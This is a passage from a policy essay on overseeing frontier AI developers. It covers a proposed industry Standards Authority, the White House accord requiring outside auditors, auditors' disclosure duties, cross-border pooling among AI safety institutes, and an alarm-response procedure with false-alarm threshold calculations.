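Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an industry body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The idea became public on 14 July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for US brokers.

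Hassabis's proposal, as the Council on Foreign Relations describes it, would have companies submit models up to 30 days before release to be tested for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to release a model in the United States.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without the order and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027.

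金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a Chinese summary of the press reports, lists the planned functions:

- supporting outside safety tests before a model's release
- making rules for reporting incidents
- turning the developers' voluntary safety promises into detailed standards
- setting qualifications for independent auditors of models and laboratories

The working group had not decided whether the Authority would test models itself, which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation does now, and no one had set out its enforcement powers. OpenAI has confirmed that the three companies are working on a standards body, but most of these details come from unnamed sources. By early December there appeared to be no report of its launch.

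Pooling incident data is not among the reported functions, though the Authority could still set the common definitions that a network needs.

US brokers who deal with the public must generally belong to FINRA, so expulsion can end their business. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. If the government were not involved in the Standards Authority, a developer could apparently leave it and go on selling its models, and no public body could reject a rule that suited the founders.

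Reports name only three founders. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised President Trump against the idea. No hospital, bank or other user of AI appears among the planners, nor does any Chinese developer. The maker of the hospital software in the earlier example would probably fall outside the Authority's remit, because its product is not a frontier model.

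The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, has accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the executive accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

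Rules can favour established companies even if nobody intends it. If every model needed a $5 million audit before release, the cost would be 0.05% of revenue for a developer with sales of $10 billion, and 10% for one with sales of $50 million. The network's founders could also choose tests that their own safeguards already pass.

Hassabis doubts that a body could afford the expensive computing and scarce experts that large-scale tests need unless most of its funding came from industry. Limiting the tests to the most powerful systems would also exempt most small companies. A cartel would not normally want federal oversight, but the three developers asked for it before giving up on it.

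This reply explains why industry should pay for testing but not why it should write the rules. The Council on Foreign Relations piece would have only neutral funders outside the industry pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean, while AI companies would fund shared testing tools that any evaluator could use. It would keep evaluation separate from both. A network could adopt the same division, with companies paying for its computers but having no vote on what counts as an incident.

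### Could outside auditors become the members?

A federated network needs several bodies that each monitor their own group of organisations. The largest US developers promised to hire some of these bodies on 29 September 2026, when Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's name for AI).

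*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company runs internal controls on its models, has an internal team check those controls, hires an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and has an independent board committee receive the reports. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

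The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed on several with the administration's AI task force. The dates below are from *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story published in The Jerusalem Post.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety; announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
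| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls; aim for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance |

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no set date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet the December deadline and still have no completed audit a year later.

These auditors would start with few of the four properties. The company chooses and pays them, their access depends on their contracts, and they can't order anyone to act. They must report to a committee of the company's own board. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also asks who audits the auditors, but Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit if accredited auditors were required.

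Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that each frontier developer engage at least one qualified evaluator to publish a review of its tests and risk reports. It also proposes that governments and industry set standards for evaluators and make sure they have money and access. Published reviews would be useful to a network, but would come too late to raise an alarm and would leave out whatever the developer kept secret.

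Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since gone further. In September he conceded that, however long Anthropic's risk reports are, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line that Ball (2026) singles out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation, one of which would place outside evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access", as Mowshowitz (2026) calls it in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

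Such evaluators would suit a network better than visiting auditors. If a safeguard failed in March, an auditor who came every January would learn of it ten months later, if at all, while an evaluator who attended the company's meetings might hear the same day. But an evaluator who works beside the same engineers for years may start to think like them. A law could reduce this risk by having a public body pay the evaluators and by moving them to another company every year or two, but no such law exists.

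### What auditors would have to be free to disclose

Auditors normally promise to keep a client's information secret. If one firm audited three developers and found the same weakness in all three, an ordinary promise of this kind could prevent it from warning a fourth. To join a network, auditors would need contracts or a law that let them do five things:

1. Send the agreed figures to the network on schedule, without asking the client each time.
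2. Answer the network's follow-up questions, such as whether incidents rose after a particular supplier's update, without naming the client.
3. Warn a named authority of a severe danger, even if the client objects.
4. Keep their working papers, and open them to investigators under conditions agreed in advance.
5. Do all of this in good faith without the client being able to sue them or dismiss them for it.

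Everything else could stay secret, including model weights, customers' names, costs and release dates. UK financial law offers a precedent. Auditors of banks must report certain serious matters to the regulators, and they don't breach their duty to the client if they do so in good faith and reasonably believe the information is relevant.

A contract alone would probably not be enough. If five audit firms insisted on these terms and a sixth didn't, a developer with something to hide would hire the sixth. So every auditor would have to accept the terms to qualify. The Standards Authority could write them into its requirements if its members accepted them, and a government could put them into law.

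An auditor with only one client would contribute more by answering joint questions and passing on warnings than by adding up counts, because its counts would all come from one company. Auditors of hospitals or banks, with dozens of clients each, could also add up counts.

### Pooling across borders

The nearest thing to an international federation of AI overseers is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government institutes that countries launched at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and the EU, but not China.

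The network concentrates on how to measure AI. Its members have run joint tests in which several institutes examine the same models, including AI agents, and compare methods and results. These tests are valuable preparation, since two institutes can't pool their findings until they know they would score the same model alike. But the network does not appear to collect incident counts from its members or run a shared warning system.

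Before the institutes first met, The Future Society, a nonprofit, considered how they might go further. According to *Safer together*, its summary of that work, an international network could set up protocols for sharing data and communicating in an emergency.

The Future Society also lists obstacles, including different national priorities and laws, unequal resources and the difficulty of handling sensitive data. If institutes specialised and came to depend on one another, a diplomatic quarrel could leave a gap that nobody else was ready to fill.

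The institutes would also need a secretariat, which could rotate between countries, stay in one country or sit inside an organisation such as the OECD or the United Nations. Rotation would share control, but an alarm system works badly if its staff and contacts keep changing. Keeping the secretariat in one country would be more stable, though other countries might suspect bias. An international organisation could offer legal immunity, which might help protect confidential records, but its procedures could slow an urgent warning.

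Secrecy rules limit what any secretariat would receive. Evaluators currently get access to models at each company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time, according to a Council on Foreign Relations publication. An institute in London might therefore find a flaw that it could not legally describe to its counterpart in Tokyo. Intelligence agencies also often share information on condition that the recipient does not pass it on without permission.

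Some findings are dangerous in themselves. The same authors warn that a body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Treating its findings too much like intelligence could make it a branch of the intelligence services in all but name, while treating them too little like intelligence might leave capabilities that matter for national security unexamined. A network could have less to keep secret if it separated warnings from the evidence behind them. It could send every developer a message such as "check today that your test environment can't reach the internet", and share the details of the attack with only a few cleared specialists.

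Chinese developers are missing from the main Western channels. None belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, and the antitrust bill of July 2026 treats China as a hostile country. Yet organisations around the world use Chinese models, many of which anyone can download. A fault in one of them could spread through several countries without the model's developer reporting to a Western overseer.

Chinese companies and European academics have some contact on AI safety. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), as did experts from Cambridge, Southampton and the Technical University of Munich. It calls for coordinated incident reporting and joint response. It also assesses 24 countries from public information and finds that fewer than 30% (at most seven) have relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents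 and sharing near misses. So the first difficulty for most of these countries is that they have little national data to pool.

Overseers could cover part of the gap by collecting reports from users. A Spanish hospital that runs a Chinese model can report the model's failures to a Spanish overseer, whether or not the developer cooperates. Overseers would also have to warn users directly, because a developer can't recall a model that thousands of organisations have already downloaded.

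### From alarm to action

A network should settle who does what before its first alarm. The procedure below is a suggestion, and its time limits are illustrative.

| Step | Who is responsible | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the alarm and tell every member | The network's analysts | Same day |
| 2. Check whether the rise is real | The oversight bodies whose figures rose, plus one whose figures didn't | 2 days |
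| 3. Tell the supplier, the organisations that use the product and the regulator named in advance | The network's director | 1 day after the check, or immediately if lives may be at risk |
| 4. Confirm the fault, dispute it or repair it | The supplier | 3 days after the warning |
| 5. Order a change, or give written reasons for not doing so | The named regulator | 7 days after the warning |
| 6. Publish what happened, without confidential details | The network | 30 days after the decision |

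In the hospital example, the twelve bodies would first look for ordinary explanations. Two of them might have counted the same cases, or several hospitals might have found more misses because they had started re-reading more scans. If neither had happened, the bodies would ask which hospitals had installed the supplier's update and when.

If the regulator missed its deadline, the case would pass automatically to a named superior. This would prevent twelve overseers from each assuming that another had called the supplier.

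Each hospital can stop using the software or have a radiologist re-read the scans, and the supplier can reverse its update, all without an order. If they refuse, a medical-device regulator can usually intervene. For general-purpose models in the EU, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The United States has no clear equivalent for frontier models. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force is building a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Its leaders have told companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October, and it has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle the government's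 approach. For now, a network's warning about a US frontier model might reach the task force and lead only to a request.

Even if nobody can order the named authority to act, it could still have a duty to reply in public, much as authorities must answer the European Systemic Risk Board's recommendations.

The network should set its alarm threshold according to how much harm a false alarm would do. The sixty hospitals normally report about 12 missed bleeds a month, and a faulty update doubles that to 24. Suppose such a fault appears once every 100 months on average and continues until the network detects it.

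| Alarm set at | False alarms | Chance of catching the fault in its first month | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 a month | Once in 16 months | 91% | About 1 in 7 |
| 24 a month | Once in 57 years | 53% | About 7 in 8 |

The lower threshold would catch the fault about 0.8 months sooner on average, which would prevent about ten missed bleeds. The network would also investigate about six false alarms every 100 months. If each check took one day at each of the twelve bodies, that would add about 75 days of work over that period, which is small compared with the benefit to ten patients.

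The calculation changes when responding to a false alarm costs more than a check. A precaution is worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the harm it would prevent. If another month of the fault would do $3 million of harm, paying radiologists $300,000 to re-read that month's scans is worthwhile if the chance is above 10%. Withdrawing the software delays other patients' diagnoses at a cost of $2.4 million, so it is worthwhile only if the chance is above 80%. A count of 18 would justify the second readings, and a count of 24 would justify withdrawal as well.

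Frequent false alarms also cause harms that this formula doesn't include. People start to ignore them, and a supplier that the network wrongly names in public may lose customers and stop cooperating. Early warnings should therefore go privately to those who can check them, clearly labelled as unconfirmed.

Overseers are still more likely to err towards silence, because an official who raises a false alarm gets blamed at once, while patients harmed by a delay may never learn that anyone had a warning. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors waited for more evidence under similar pressure. Requiring a signed, dated reason for every decision not to act would mean that someone has to defend it.
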